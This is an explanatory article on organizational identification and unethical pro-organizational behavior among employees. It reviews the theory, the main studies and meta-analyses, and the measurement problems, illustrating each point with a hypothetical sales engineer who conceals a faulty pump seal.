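# Organizational overidentification and unethical pro-organizational behavior

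## What identification, overidentification and unethical pro-organizational behavior mean

Unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) is wrongdoing that people commit to benefit an organization they belong to, most often their employer. The management researchers Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham introduced the term around 2010. Much of the research since then has tried to link UPB to organizational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in an organization and feel its successes and failures as their own.

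Suppose a sales engineer at a pump manufacturer knows that a seal on the current model fails early. When a customer asks about reliability, she talks about the warranty and doesn't mention the seal. She earns no commission on the order, but she thinks of the company as hers and doesn't want it to lose the order to a rival or have a bad quarter. Her silence is unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB). Her feeling that the company's trouble is her own is organizational identification. She would be overidentified if she had so little sense of herself apart from the company that its interests were more or less the only ones she could see. Whether her identification caused her silence is a separate, empirical question. In BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, Bingham gives similarly ordinary examples of people who lie to placate customers, sell unsafe products or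 shred documents, sometimes putting their own jobs at risk.

### Organizational identification

The concept of identification comes from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. The theory holds that people's picture of themselves comes partly from the groups they belong to, such as a nationality, a football club or an employer. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, quote Tajfel's definition of social identity, which includes both the knowledge of belonging and "the value and emotional significance attached to that membership." People judge their groups by comparing them with others, and because they generally want to think well of themselves, they want their own group to come out ahead. This gives each member a personal stake in the group's reputation. Tajfel and Turner expected bias against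 outsiders only where members identify strongly, the groups compare themselves and compete, and the rival matters to the group's standing.

*Social identity theory*, a short overview of the field, distinguishes the strength of an identity (how strongly someone identifies with a group) from its content (the group's features and norms). Two people can identify equally strongly with their employers even if one employer values blunt honesty and the other values closing deals.

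Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, brought these ideas into management research. They defined social identification as a perception of oneness with a group of persons, and treated the employer as one such group. In *Alumni and their alma mater*, Mael and Ashforth (1992) defined identification with an organization more fully, as perceived oneness with it together with the experience of its successes and failures as one's own. They studied 297 alumni of an all-male religious college rather than employees. Alumni who identified more with the college were more likely to give it money, recommend it to their children and attend its events. Those who saw the college as distinctive and prestigious identified with it more, as did those who had studied there longer. Rivalry with other colleges made no detectable difference to identification.

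Mael and Ashforth's six-item scale is still the most frequently used measure of identification, according to *Corporate Social Responsibility and Cheating Behavior*, a survey study that used it. One item reads "When someone criticizes my company, it feels like a personal insult." Another is about saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the organization. Respondents usually rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a higher score means stronger identification.

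A high score on such a scale should reflect lasting identification, in which the organization has become part of how a person sees themselves across many situations. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish this from what psychologists can produce in a laboratory by giving strangers a group label, a sense of membership that ends with the session. Experiments that use such labels are therefore a weak substitute for studying people who have spent years at a firm.

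The organization may not be the group that matters most to an employee. In *Back to the Future* (2024), a look back at their 1989 article, Ashforth and Mael write that they would now give more space to emotion and to other targets of identification, because those targets often matter more than the organization. A hospital pharmacist, for example, may identify with pharmacy first and the hospital second. If the two conflict, a survey that covers only identification with the hospital won't detect it.

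People most easily confuse identification with commitment. A committed employee has a positive attitude toward the organization, but in Ashforth and colleagues' account, the self and the organization remain separate. An employee who identifies with the organization has made it part of their idea of who they are. For example, when the media attacked the Port Authority's image as a humane organization, its members felt angry, frustrated and disappointed, much as people do when someone insults them personally. Commitment can also transfer to another employer that inspires the same attitude, while identification is specific to a particular organization. The questionnaires for the two overlap somewhat. One well-known commitment scale includes a statement about feeling the organization's problems as one's own, which could just as well be an identification item. Statistical tests can still tell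 the two kinds of scale apart, although people who score high on one often score high on the other.

Job satisfaction is a narrower concept. Payne (2023), in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, takes it to mean contentment with one's job and positive feelings about it. A technician may like the hours and the pay but feel nothing for the firm. A charity worker may identify strongly with the charity and still find the daily work miserable.

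### Overidentification

The idea that people can identify too strongly with an organization is most closely associated with a 1998 chapter by Janet Dukerich, Roderick Kramer and Judi McLean Parks. Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, summarize it as a pathology in which a person relies almost entirely on membership of the organization to meet their needs. Because such people have little identity separate from the organization, they may suppress disagreement, support unethical behavior and work too much.

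Ashforth and colleagues give a longer list of the problems that Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks saw in overidentification. Overidentified members trust one another automatically, so they see less need to intervene when a colleague does something questionable. They keep quiet when they should voice doubts, and the organization learns and adapts more slowly. Members also lose the ability to question whether what the organization does is ethical, and they may behave unethically on its behalf. Most of these problems involve failing to object, and only one involves active wrongdoing. In the pump company, the overidentified colleague might never mislead a customer herself but also never wonder why the engineer's reliability figures look so good. Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks were suggesting what would probably happen and had not shown that it does.

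Conroy and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the harm that high identification can do, whether or not it reaches that extreme. They concluded that it can lead to unethical behavior, resistance to organizational change, lower performance, conflict between people, negative emotions and reduced well-being. Lower performance is surprising, since managers usually encourage identification to get more out of people. Ashforth and colleagues mention an early study in which researchers in a research-and-development setting who identified more with their organization were less effective and less creative. Other work has linked identification to sticking with a failing project. Conroy and colleagues also found that the damage depends on factors including threats to the person's identity, the nature of the work, the person's morality and what else they identify with.

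None of this makes identification bad on balance. Conroy and colleagues wrote their review to correct a literature they considered too optimistic, but they acknowledge that employees who identify with their organization tend to be more satisfied, less inclined to leave and more willing to go beyond their job requirements.

Overidentification is hard to find in the data because most studies measure only how much people identify. An employee can agree strongly with all six of Mael and Ashforth's statements and still have a marriage, a religion and a professional conscience that would stop her from misleading anyone. A picture-based measure comes a little closer. Lauzier and Durand (2026), in *Examination of the reliability and validity of a French adaptation*, tested a version in which respondents choose among seven pairs of circles, with one circle representing themselves and the other the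 organization. The circles are apart in the first pair and coincide in the seventh. Someone who picks the seventh pair has described the condition that worried Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks. But the instructions present that choice as total identification, so a respondent may pick it only to indicate that she identifies strongly.

### Unethical pro-organizational behavior

*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) gives the standard definition of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB). As Payne quotes it, UPB consists of actions "intended to promote the effective functioning of the organization or its members" that also "violate core societal values, mores, laws, or standards of proper conduct." The standards are society's, so an act can follow company policy, or earn a bonus, and still be UPB. Breaking a company rule is not UPB if nobody outside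 the company would see anything wrong with it.

The other half of the definition is intention, which excludes honest mistakes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Moving Beyond Initiative*, give the example of an employee who sells a product without knowing that it is defective, which is not UPB. It would be UPB if the employee knew about the defect and sold the product anyway to save the company money. This holds even if customers find out and leave and the company ends up worse off, because the employee meant to help. Wrongdoing meant only to benefit oneself, such as padding an expense claim or hiding the faulty seal purely to protect a commission, is not UPB either.

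In practice, motives are harder to tell apart. Payne and *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both give Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of UPB. Engineers developed a device that manipulated emissions tests so that cars would pass. The device clearly benefited the company until it was discovered, but we can only infer that the engineers built it for the company's sake and not mainly to keep their jobs.

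UPB can be a commission or an omission. In a commission, the employee does something wrong, as in Payne's example of falsifying a report so that a new product reaches the market. In an omission, the employee withholds something they should have said, such as critical information that would lose the company a sale. The pump engineer's silence is an omission. Omissions are probably harder for outsiders to spot, since there is no false document to find.

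The same person can also help the company in decent ways. *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior* describes a salesperson who exaggerates the merits of the company's products to clients and also defends the company when others criticize it. Management researchers call the second act organizational citizenship behavior, which is voluntary effort beyond the formal job that benefits the organization. A manager who saw only this second act might well consider the salesperson a model employee.

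Obedience is harder to classify. UPB is usually considered discretionary, meaning that no leader has ordered it and no job description includes it. On that view, an employee who reluctantly misleads a customer on the boss's orders is not engaging in UPB. Wang and colleagues argue that this view is too narrow and that much UPB is compulsory, done under pressure from a manager or from performance targets. They collected 120 cases by interviewing 30 Chinese workers and putting open questions to 72 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Two raters classed 44 of the cases as active and 76 as compulsory. This split is weak evidence of how common each kind is, because one of the Zhihu questions asked whether the respondent had ever been forced to do something immoral for the organization's benefit. It does show that people readily recall compulsory cases, in which identification may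 play no part.

Most studies measure UPB with a six-item scale from Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. Resende, Guimarães and Porto (2026), in *Observed Unethical Behavior at Work and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, reproduce the original wording. On the condition that it would help the organization, the first item reads: "I would misrepresent the truth to make my organization look good." The other five cover

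- exaggerating the truth about products or services to customers
- withholding negative information about the company or its products from customers
- giving an incompetent colleague a good recommendation, in the hope that another organization will take them
- holding back a refund from a customer whom the company overcharged by accident
- concealing damaging information from the public.

Five of the six items involve saying something false or withholding information, and none involves skipping a safety test or putting someone in physical danger. The scale therefore mostly measures willingness to deceive.

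Respondents rate each of the six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers average the answers. The items are hypothetical ("I would"), although Li and colleagues note that some studies use the scale to measure actual behavior. Resende and colleagues changed the subject from "I" to "other employees," hoping for franker answers. Brazilian workers averaged 2.29 on this version, which is toward the disagreeing end of the scale.

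### Four statistical terms

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two things go together. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Li and colleagues follow a common convention in which 0.10 to 0.29 is weak, 0.30 to 0.49 is moderate and 0.50 or more is strong. Squaring the number gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to about 8 percent. A correlation does not show whether either thing causes the other. For instance, Resende and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the misconduct that employees had observed at work and the UPB they expected of their colleagues. Misconduct may spread, or people with a low opinion of their colleagues may have given negative answers to both sets of questions.

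A mediator is a variable through which researchers think one thing affects another. Umphress and Bingham proposed that identification leads to UPB through a mediator called neutralization, in which people overlook the moral content of an act. Later work mostly studies a similar process, moral disengagement. If identification led to UPB only through such processes, an identified employee who kept the moral question in mind would be no more likely than anyone else to mislead a customer.

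A moderator is a variable that makes a relationship stronger or weaker. In 2010, Umphress and colleagues tested one such variable, the belief that people should repay good treatment with good treatment. They found that strongly identified employees were more willing to engage in UPB when they held that belief strongly.

A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many earlier studies, normally giving more weight to the larger ones, and is most useful when those studies disagree. Li and colleagues combined 55 studies with 18,074 participants, partly because some researchers had found that employees who engage in UPB are more satisfied with their jobs and others had found that they are less satisfied. The pooled correlation between UPB and positive work attitudes was −0.08, with a margin of error from −0.39 to 0.25, so the direction is still unclear. Most of the studies also used the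 same six-item scale, and pooling their results would not correct any flaw in that scale.

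## How identification can lead to wrongdoing

The usual account of how identification leads to UPB has five steps. The organization becomes part of how an employee sees herself, so its gains and losses start to feel like her own. Then something that would help the organization conflicts with an ordinary moral rule. She reasons the conflict away, and she acts. For the pump company's sales engineer, the conflict arises when the customer asks about reliability. An honest answer might lose the order, and that would hurt her even though she has no commission at stake. If she believes that people shouldn't deceive their customers, she has to reason away the conflict before she can change the subject to the warranty with a clear conscience. Most of the theory is about how she does this.

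Some evidence suggests that employees who identify with a company take its conduct personally. Vanderbilt University's *Shame versus guilt when your company misbehaves* (2010) describes research by the management professor Ray Friedman on how employees react when their company does wrong. Those who identified with the company felt the most shame. They also wanted to hide from the bad act and distance themselves from the company, which made them the most likely to quit. Employees who felt guilt were more likely to sympathize with the victims and try to repair the damage. Taking the company's conduct personally therefore doesn't by itself lead employees to lie for it, since those who can't bear its disgrace might leave instead of covering it up.

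### Umphress and Bingham's model

In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham propose a theoretical model for researchers to test, in which UPB has two sources. One is identification, and the other is positive social exchange, a relationship in which employer and employee keep doing each other favors. An employee whose manager was generous about her sick leave may feel that she owes the company something, even if she doesn't identify with it. In the model, both sources lead to UPB through neutralization, and features of the person and the situation strengthen or weaken these links.

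Umphress and Bingham made neutralization a mediator between identification and unethical behavior, which means that identifying with the company must itself make people neutralize more. If identification supplied the motive and neutralization independently removed the obstacle, neutralization would instead be a moderator, and identification would matter more for people who neutralize easily. Identification might increase neutralization for at least two reasons. People who badly want to reach a conclusion tend to find arguments for it, and membership gives them an argument unavailable to outsiders, that the act was for the company.

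The model is less clear about what neutralization involves. Umphress and Bingham write about overlooking the moral content of an act, but the theory that the term comes from is about excuses, and people can only excuse a moral problem they have noticed. An engineer who never notices that her silence might deceive the customer has no conflict to reason away.

### The appeal to higher loyalties

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) doubted the view, influential at the time, that juvenile delinquents belonged to a subculture that considered breaking the law right. Many delinquents seemed to feel guilt or shame when caught. They often admired honest people, and they had firm ideas about whom it was acceptable to rob. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence for guilt was clinical or impressionistic, but if it was right, delinquents were breaking rules they believed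 in.

Moral rules have exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for enemy soldiers in combat, and criminal law recognizes defenses such as necessity and self-defense. Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents add exceptions of their own, which seem valid to them but not to a court. They sorted these into five techniques: denying responsibility, denying that the act hurt anyone, claiming that the victim deserved it, condemning the people who condemn the act, and appealing to higher loyalties.

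Someone who appeals to higher loyalties puts the demands of a small group, such as a gang or a circle of friends, ahead of those of society. Sykes and Matza summed up the excuse as "I didn't do it for myself." They stressed that such a person may accept the rule he is breaking but feel that another obligation, such as never informing on a friend, is more pressing. They thought that law-abiding people would recognize this reasoning, and that delinquents differ from them only in how far they take it.

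This technique fits UPB better than the other four do. A bookkeeper who steals from her employer can tell herself that the firm won't miss the money or that it deserved the loss, but not that she did it for the firm. The pump engineer can truthfully tell herself that she acted for the firm. This excuse should carry more weight the more she identifies with the company, because her obligations to it will seem greater. Chen, Sheldon and colleagues, in *For the Sake of the Ingroup*, describe a similar pattern in employees with collectivist values, who put the group's interests before their own. These values restrain wrongdoing that serves only the employee but strengthen the motivation for wrongdoing on the group's behalf.

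A higher loyalty can be sincere, since people do have obligations to their colleagues. Suppose the order would keep the factory open, and the engineer decides after careful thought that two hundred jobs matter more than a full answer about a seal. She may be wrong, but she hasn't ignored her conscience. Another engineer might give herself the same reason because she wants to stop feeling bad. Their answers on most questionnaires would look the same.

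### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a more detailed theory of how people get past their own moral standards. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people refrain from wrongdoing largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But their standards restrain them only when they apply those standards to the act. They can avoid doing so by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, its consequences or its victims. Because their standards don't change, someone can be scrupulous at home and deceptive at work.

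Bandura described eight mechanisms of this kind. Most of his examples are atrocities, but the mechanisms also apply to a sales call. Here is how each might work at the pump company.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy purpose | "If we lose this order, people in the factory lose their jobs." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a harmless name | The sales team's term for not mentioning the seal is "staying on message." |
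| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "Our rival fakes its pressure tests. I only left something out." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to someone in authority | "The sales director wrote the script." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group | "Engineering, legal and sales all saw the data sheet." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores the harm or plays it down | "The worst a leaking seal can do is wet the floor." |
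| Dehumanization | Stops seeing the victims as people | Customers become "accounts." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "A competent buyer would have asked for the failure data." |

Bandura thought that moral justification, euphemism and advantageous comparison were the most powerful set of mechanisms. They can let a person feel proud because she thinks she is saving jobs, whereas blaming the sales director only helps her avoid guilt. In *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt?*, a study of juvenile delinquents in Serbia, Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić (2018) judged Bandura's mechanisms almost identical to Sykes and Matza's techniques. They matched the appeal to higher loyalties with the set that Bandura thought most powerful. If they are right, this appeal, the excuse that comes most easily to loyal employees, is also one of the most effective.

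Identification probably matters less for some of the other mechanisms, such as blaming the boss, which anyone with a boss can do. But Bandura's observation about obedience fits identified employees well. He distinguishes a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions. People who felt neither would be unreliable, because they would stop working whenever the boss left the room. The people who carry out harmful policies best have a strong sense of duty and little sense of accountability. The pump engineer, for example, might stay late to fix a colleague's quotation and never wonder what happens at the customer's plant when the seal fails.

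Members of an organization may also learn excuses for wrongdoing from one another, as Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *The suspension of morality in organisations*. Their examples include "we just 'gloss over' certain facts to our customers" and the claim that nobody has proved that the products do any harm. They surveyed workers in four studies, three with about 300 people each and one with 3,050 people in 113 organizations. Workers who thought that their organization made such excuses were more likely to engage in UPB and to keep silent about wrongdoing. This perception was closely related to workers' own moral disengagement but statistically distinct from it.

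These findings allow a different explanation of the pump engineer's silence. Perhaps everyone on the sales floor talks about "staying on message," and a new colleague who feels nothing for the company would pick up the phrase and the habit of keeping quiet within a month. In that case, the excuse explains the engineer's silence and her identification with the company is incidental. Identification might still affect how readily she adopts the phrase, but Fida and colleagues' results don't show whether it does.

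In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) raise another complication by treating moral disengagement as a fairly stable trait, a general tendency to make excuses that people bring to any job. They developed a short questionnaire to measure it. The trait predicted self-reported unethical behavior, a decision to commit fraud and a self-serving decision at work. It also predicted supervisors' and coworkers' reports of a person's conduct, which are stronger evidence because they don't depend on people being frank about themselves. But a stable trait is a poor candidate for a mediator, because identifying with a company can't cause a tendency that people had before they joined. For Umphress and Bingham's model to work, identification must change how people think about particular acts, whatever their general tendency.

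Moore and colleagues also suggest that many unethical acts may be impulsive or intuitive. The pump engineer might answer the customer in two seconds, without any reasoning. She could still be relying on an excuse she had absorbed long before, but her thinking would not have followed the sequence of conflict, reasoning and act.

### Chen, Chen and Sheldon's three studies

Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win*, tested whether identification leads to UPB through moral disengagement. They ran two survey studies and a vignette experiment, in which people respond to a short written scenario, across China and the United States.

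In the first study, people who identified more with their organization engaged in more UPB, and moral disengagement mediated the link. Researchers test for mediation by checking whether people who identify more also disengage more, and whether, among people who identify equally strongly, those who disengage more also engage in more UPB. Multiplying the sizes of these two relationships gives the indirect effect, the part of the link that would run through disengagement if the model were correct.

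The second study found the same pattern, and the indirect effect was stronger among employees who perceived more competition in their industry. Chen and colleagues had predicted this from social identity theory, since rivals give strongly identified employees more reason to relax their standards.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but competition could have the same effect by making excuses easier to find. An engineer in a cutthroat industry can point to a rival who behaves worse or say that an honest company wouldn't survive. Neither excuse requires her to feel threatened. Relying on perceptions is also a problem, because two people at the same company may disagree about how fierce the competition is, and the one with something to excuse has a reason to think it is fiercer.

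Research outside the literature on identification also suggests that competition affects moral thinking. *Competition and cheating* tested whether competition makes people cheat by arousing a desire to win or by making them less aware of the moral side of what they are doing. Five experiments and a field study, with students and working adults in India and the United States, supported the second explanation. The effect was weaker in people for whom being moral was a more accessible part of how they saw themselves.

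This broadly supports Chen and colleagues, since in both cases competition is associated with weaker moral restraint. But reduced awareness seems closer to overlooking a moral problem than excusing it. The difference affects what a company should do. If the pump engineer doesn't notice that she is deceiving anyone, a reminder on the quotation form might be enough. If she has noticed and decided that the company's survival comes first, she already has a reason to disregard the reminder.

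Chen and colleagues' third study reproduced the findings in a vignette experiment to provide stronger evidence that the relationships are causal. This was needed partly because the surveys couldn't show that the excuses came before the acts.

### Whether the excuse comes before the act

In 1957, Sykes and Matza thought there was reason to believe that justifications also come before an offense and make it possible, though people commonly thought of them as something offenders make up afterward to protect themselves from blame. They presented this as a hypothesis and called the existing research scattered and fragmentary.

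The engineer at the pump company could justify misleading a customer either before or after she does it. She might decide on Monday that the factory's jobs come first, and mislead the customer on Tuesday. Or she might panic when the customer asks, change the subject, and justify it to herself on the drive home. She could also do both, because an excuse she makes after misleading one customer can help her justify misleading the next. Bandura describes a similar process, in which people begin with milder acts that cause them some discomfort, and repeating those acts weakens their self-reproach, so they can go further. He quotes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first the guard would think about it after getting home, but eventually "it was just another job." Taking part in the executions changed the guard's moral reactions at least as much as those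 reactions allowed the guard to take part.

A survey that measures identification, disengagement and UPB can't show which causes which. As a hypothetical example, suppose identification correlates with disengagement at 0.30, and disengagement correlates with UPB at 0.50. If identification affects UPB only through disengagement, a simple linear model predicts that identification and UPB will correlate at 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Two other explanations predict the same three correlations, so even a larger sample wouldn't help distinguish among them. One is that people who make excuses readily tend, for that reason, both to identify with their employers and to lie for them. The other is that the chain runs backward, so that people who lie for a company make excuses for it, and making those excuses leads them to identify with it more closely.

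The same invented data also fit the order in the drive-home example, where identification leads to UPB and UPB leads to excuses. In that order, identification has an indirect effect on disengagement, through UPB, of about 0.07 and a direct effect of about 0.23, which add up to the observed 0.30. Researchers who report that disengagement mediates the link have usually chosen the order on theoretical grounds before running the analysis, which can show little more than that the order is possible.

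Other researchers have arranged the same variables differently. In *职场排斥对员工亲组织性非伦理行为的影响机制研究*, 张 surveyed supervisors and their subordinates at five companies in Wuhan and Shanghai to study ostracism, which means being ignored or excluded by colleagues at work. Ostracized employees engaged in more UPB. In this model ostracism is the starting point, moral disengagement is again the mediator, and identification is only a moderator. 张 also proposes a different motive, that employees do wrong for the company to repair their relationships there. An excluded employee who misleads a customer might be trying to get back into a group, while an identified one is defending a group she already feels part of, but both could give the same answers on a six-item UPB scale.

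Asking the questions at different times, as two of Fida and colleagues' studies did in two waves, helps a little. If excuses in the first wave predict UPB in the second, the excuses weren't a response to something that happened between the waves. But an employee may have been misleading customers for years before the first questionnaire. To address this, researchers would have to measure both variables in both waves and check whether excuses predict a later change in behavior. Even then, an unmeasured third factor could drive both.

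Experiments can test causation better than surveys because researchers control what comes first. In a vignette experiment, they can randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, such as one in which the main character feels deeply attached to the company and one in which she doesn't. If readers of the first version are more willing to deceive a customer, the story must have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues' third study is therefore stronger evidence of causation than their surveys. But a few paragraphs can't create the kind of identification that builds up over years in a job, and readers risk nothing by saying what they would do in a story.

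Randomizing identification or competition also doesn't show that moral disengagement leads to the unethical act. In these experiments, researchers typically measure disengagement by asking participants about it rather than assigning it. Participants who decide to deceive the customer may then agree that the deception was harmless because they have just chosen it. To show that disengagement leads to the deception, researchers have to vary disengagement itself.

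Psychologists have studied what makes people more willing to harm others, though these studies weren't about loyal employees. In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, participants acted as supervisors who could punish poor performance with what they wrongly believed were electric shocks of different strengths. Some set the punishment individually and others as a group, and the researchers described the people receiving it in humanizing, neutral or animal-like terms. Participants punished more harshly when they shared responsibility or when the description was dehumanizing, and most harshly when both were true. In another experiment that Bandura cites, people behaved more cruelly when the researchers gave aggressive acts a sanitized name than when they called them aggression.

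These experiments show that giving people an excuse can make them behave worse, which is good evidence for the last step of the route. But punishing a stranger in a laboratory is very different from withholding bad news about a seal, and nobody in the shock experiment was protecting an employer. The evidence for the last step and the evidence for identification therefore come mostly from different studies of different people. Researchers could study both together by recruiting employees who identify strongly with their company and making the excuse harder to use for a random half of them. At the pump company, that half might spend a day at the plant where a seal had failed. If identification leads to wrongdoing through these excuses, the most loyal engineers in that half should be hardly more likely than their colleagues to keep quiet. If they still kept quiet more often, something else would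 have to explain it, perhaps the sincere belief that the company comes first.

The meta-analysis *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (2023) found a fairly small average correlation of about 0.19 between organizational identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior.

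## How strong the link is, and whether loyalty is the real motive

In *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi pooled 31 samples with 8,861 participants because earlier studies had given mixed results on the link between organizational identification and UPB. The average correlation was 0.188, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.125 to 0.251, so people who identify more with their organization tend to report somewhat more UPB. An individual study can still find a much stronger link or none at all, because the interval only describes the uncertainty about the average.

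### The size of the correlation

Squaring 0.188 gives 0.035, so identification and UPB share about 3.5 percent of their variation, with a range of 1.6 to 6.3 percent across the interval. The correlation in people's raw answers is weaker, because random noise in a questionnaire pulls correlations toward zero and Dadaboyev and colleagues corrected their estimate for this. If the identification scale had a reliability of 0.85 and the UPB scale 0.80, where 1 means no random noise, a true correlation of 0.188 would appear in the answers as 0.188 × √(0.85 × 0.80), or about 0.155.

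Psychologists often translate a correlation into numbers of people. If we split employees into a more identified half and a less identified half, and also into halves more and less willing to do wrong for the company, the usual conversion adds half the correlation to 50 percent for one group and subtracts it for the other. This puts 59 in 100 of the more identified employees in the more willing half, compared with 41 in 100 of the less identified. The conversion is exact only for variables with just two values, such as yes and no. If the scores follow a bell curve and we split both at the median, the figures are closer to 56 and 44.

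A sales director who used loyalty alone to guess which engineers were in the more willing half would therefore be wrong at least 41 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Loyalty is a poor way to judge individuals, but the link could still matter to a large firm, where thousands of customers ask questions every week and one concealed defect can do a lot of damage.

Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* and also found a positive link between identification and UPB. Among the many possible causes they examined, identifying with a supervisor, feeling entitled to special treatment and having a leader who engaged in UPB also tended to go with more self-reported UPB. The two meta-analyses probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement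 between independent sets of studies would be.

Dadaboyev and colleagues also found that the link was stronger among men, but the interval for that difference started at 0.000, so the evidence is thin. Neither age nor time with the organization made a significant difference. The result for time with the organization is a little surprising, since one might expect the most troubling attachments among long-serving employees.

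### Loyalty or self-interest

In Umphress and Bingham's model, people do wrong for an employer because they identify with it or feel they owe it something. Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, tested this prosocial account against a rival in which people do it mainly for themselves. If the prosocial account is right, characteristically self-interested employees should engage in UPB less, because they care less about the company. If the rival is right, they should engage in it more, because what helps the company often helps them.

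Steele and colleagues couldn't observe motives directly, so they used meta-analysis to see what UPB correlates with. Each account predicts a pattern of correlations, which researchers call a nomological network. If people act for the company's sake, UPB should be related to other signs of concern for the company or a good relationship with it. If they act for their own sake, it should be related to signs of self-interest. Steele and colleagues derived eight hypotheses from each account.

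The data supported two of the eight prosocial hypotheses and seven of the eight self-interest hypotheses. UPB's average correlation was 0.09 with the prosocial constructs and 0.33 with the self-interested ones. Squared, those averages correspond to roughly 1 percent and 11 percent of the variation in UPB. Steele and colleagues averaged absolute values, so a negative correlation between a prosocial construct and UPB would have raised the 0.09 as much as an equally strong positive one.

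This counts against the idea that UPB is mostly misplaced devotion. Identification is more strongly linked to UPB than the typical prosocial construct is, but Dadaboyev and colleagues' figure of 0.188, about twice 0.09, is still well below 0.33.

Steele and colleagues concluded that loyalty and self-interest both play a part, and proposed a revised definition of UPB that allows for both. The standard definition is hard to apply to an engineer who hides a faulty seal partly to save the company's order and partly to impress the sales director before her annual review. The revision would make such cases easier to classify, but it would also make UPB weaker evidence of loyalty, because a company could have a lot of UPB and very few devoted employees.

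The correlations don't show why people act, however. A salesman who would lie to almost anyone for almost any reason might agree that he would exaggerate a product's merits if it helped the company, and also score high on measures of selfishness. He adds to the correlation between UPB and self-interest, but his selfishness may only mean that he has few scruples about lying, not that he expects to gain from this lie. The UPB scale makes this problem worse because its questions state the benefit to the organization and don't cover the respondent's reasons.

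The two motives can also coincide. If the pump order keeps the factory open, the engineer's silence protects her own salary along with everyone else's. An employee who owns shares in the company, or whose promotion depends on its growth, has even less reason to separate her own interests from the company's. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their two accounts may not be mutually exclusive.

In *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior*, Cheng and colleagues surveyed 218 salespeople at an internet company in Chengdu, China, about both motives. The salespeople rated how much they were motivated by concern for the company ("Because I care what happens to the company") and by a wish to look good ("Because I fear appearing irresponsible"). About a month later, they answered the UPB questions. Concern for the company correlated with UPB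 at 0.46, and the wish to look good at 0.56. The two motives correlated with each other at only 0.16, so salespeople who cared more about the company were only slightly more likely to care about their image.

Each motive was also more strongly linked to UPB when the other was high. Each extra point of concern for the company, on a five-point scale, went with 0.30 points more UPB among salespeople who cared a lot about looking good, and 0.16 points more among those who cared less. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that UPB can bring visible short-term results, while the people it harms are mostly customers whom the boss never meets. A salesperson who oversells a product may therefore look good at the job. These results come from one company, and Cheng and colleagues expect them to hold mainly where employers reward personal striving and standing out.

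Identification also makes loyalty hard to separate from self-interest, because an engineer who identifies with her company is, in a sense, protecting herself when she protects it. This kind of self-interest differs from wanting a bonus, and it is much harder for a company to influence. The company can change its bonus scheme fairly easily, but not how employees feel when a competitor wins an order.

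Researchers could learn more from people whose money and careers no longer depend on the company. Suppose the engineer owns no shares and has accepted a job in another industry, and a customer asks her about reliability the day before she leaves. If she still keeps quiet about the seal, money and promotion are unlikely to be the reason. Loyalty would be a better explanation, though habit is also possible.

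### What the questionnaires measure

Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they would do, so it shows a correlation with stated willingness, not with misconduct itself. Someone who says she would conceal damaging information may never have any to conceal, and someone who sincerely says she wouldn't may do it when a large order is at risk. The scale was still a reasonable choice for a new field, because researchers can rarely watch employees mislead customers.

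In a typical study, the same person also answers both sets of questions, which could bias the correlation in either direction. People who tend to agree with any survey statement will score high on both scales, which makes the link look stronger. But a loyal employee may not want to admit, even anonymously, that people at her company would cheat, and that would make the link look weaker. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

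Asking employees about their colleagues instead, as the Brazilian study of observed misconduct did, may overstate UPB. In *Essays in Moral Decisions* (2024), Martuza gave people chances to cheat without risk of detection and asked them to estimate how many others would do so. Across 31 comparisons with 8,127 participants, they overestimated the share who would cheat by an average of 14 percentage points. Supervisors' reports avoid this problem only if supervisors know what their staff tell customers, and often they don't.

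The scale also doesn't separate people who act voluntarily from people who feel they have no choice. The original wording of one item begins "if my organization needed me to," which a respondent could read as a favor or as an order. If many high scorers are thinking of things their boss would make them do, their answers will weaken the correlation with identification, which could be higher than 0.19 among people who act freely. Wang and colleagues developed a separate scale for compulsory acts.

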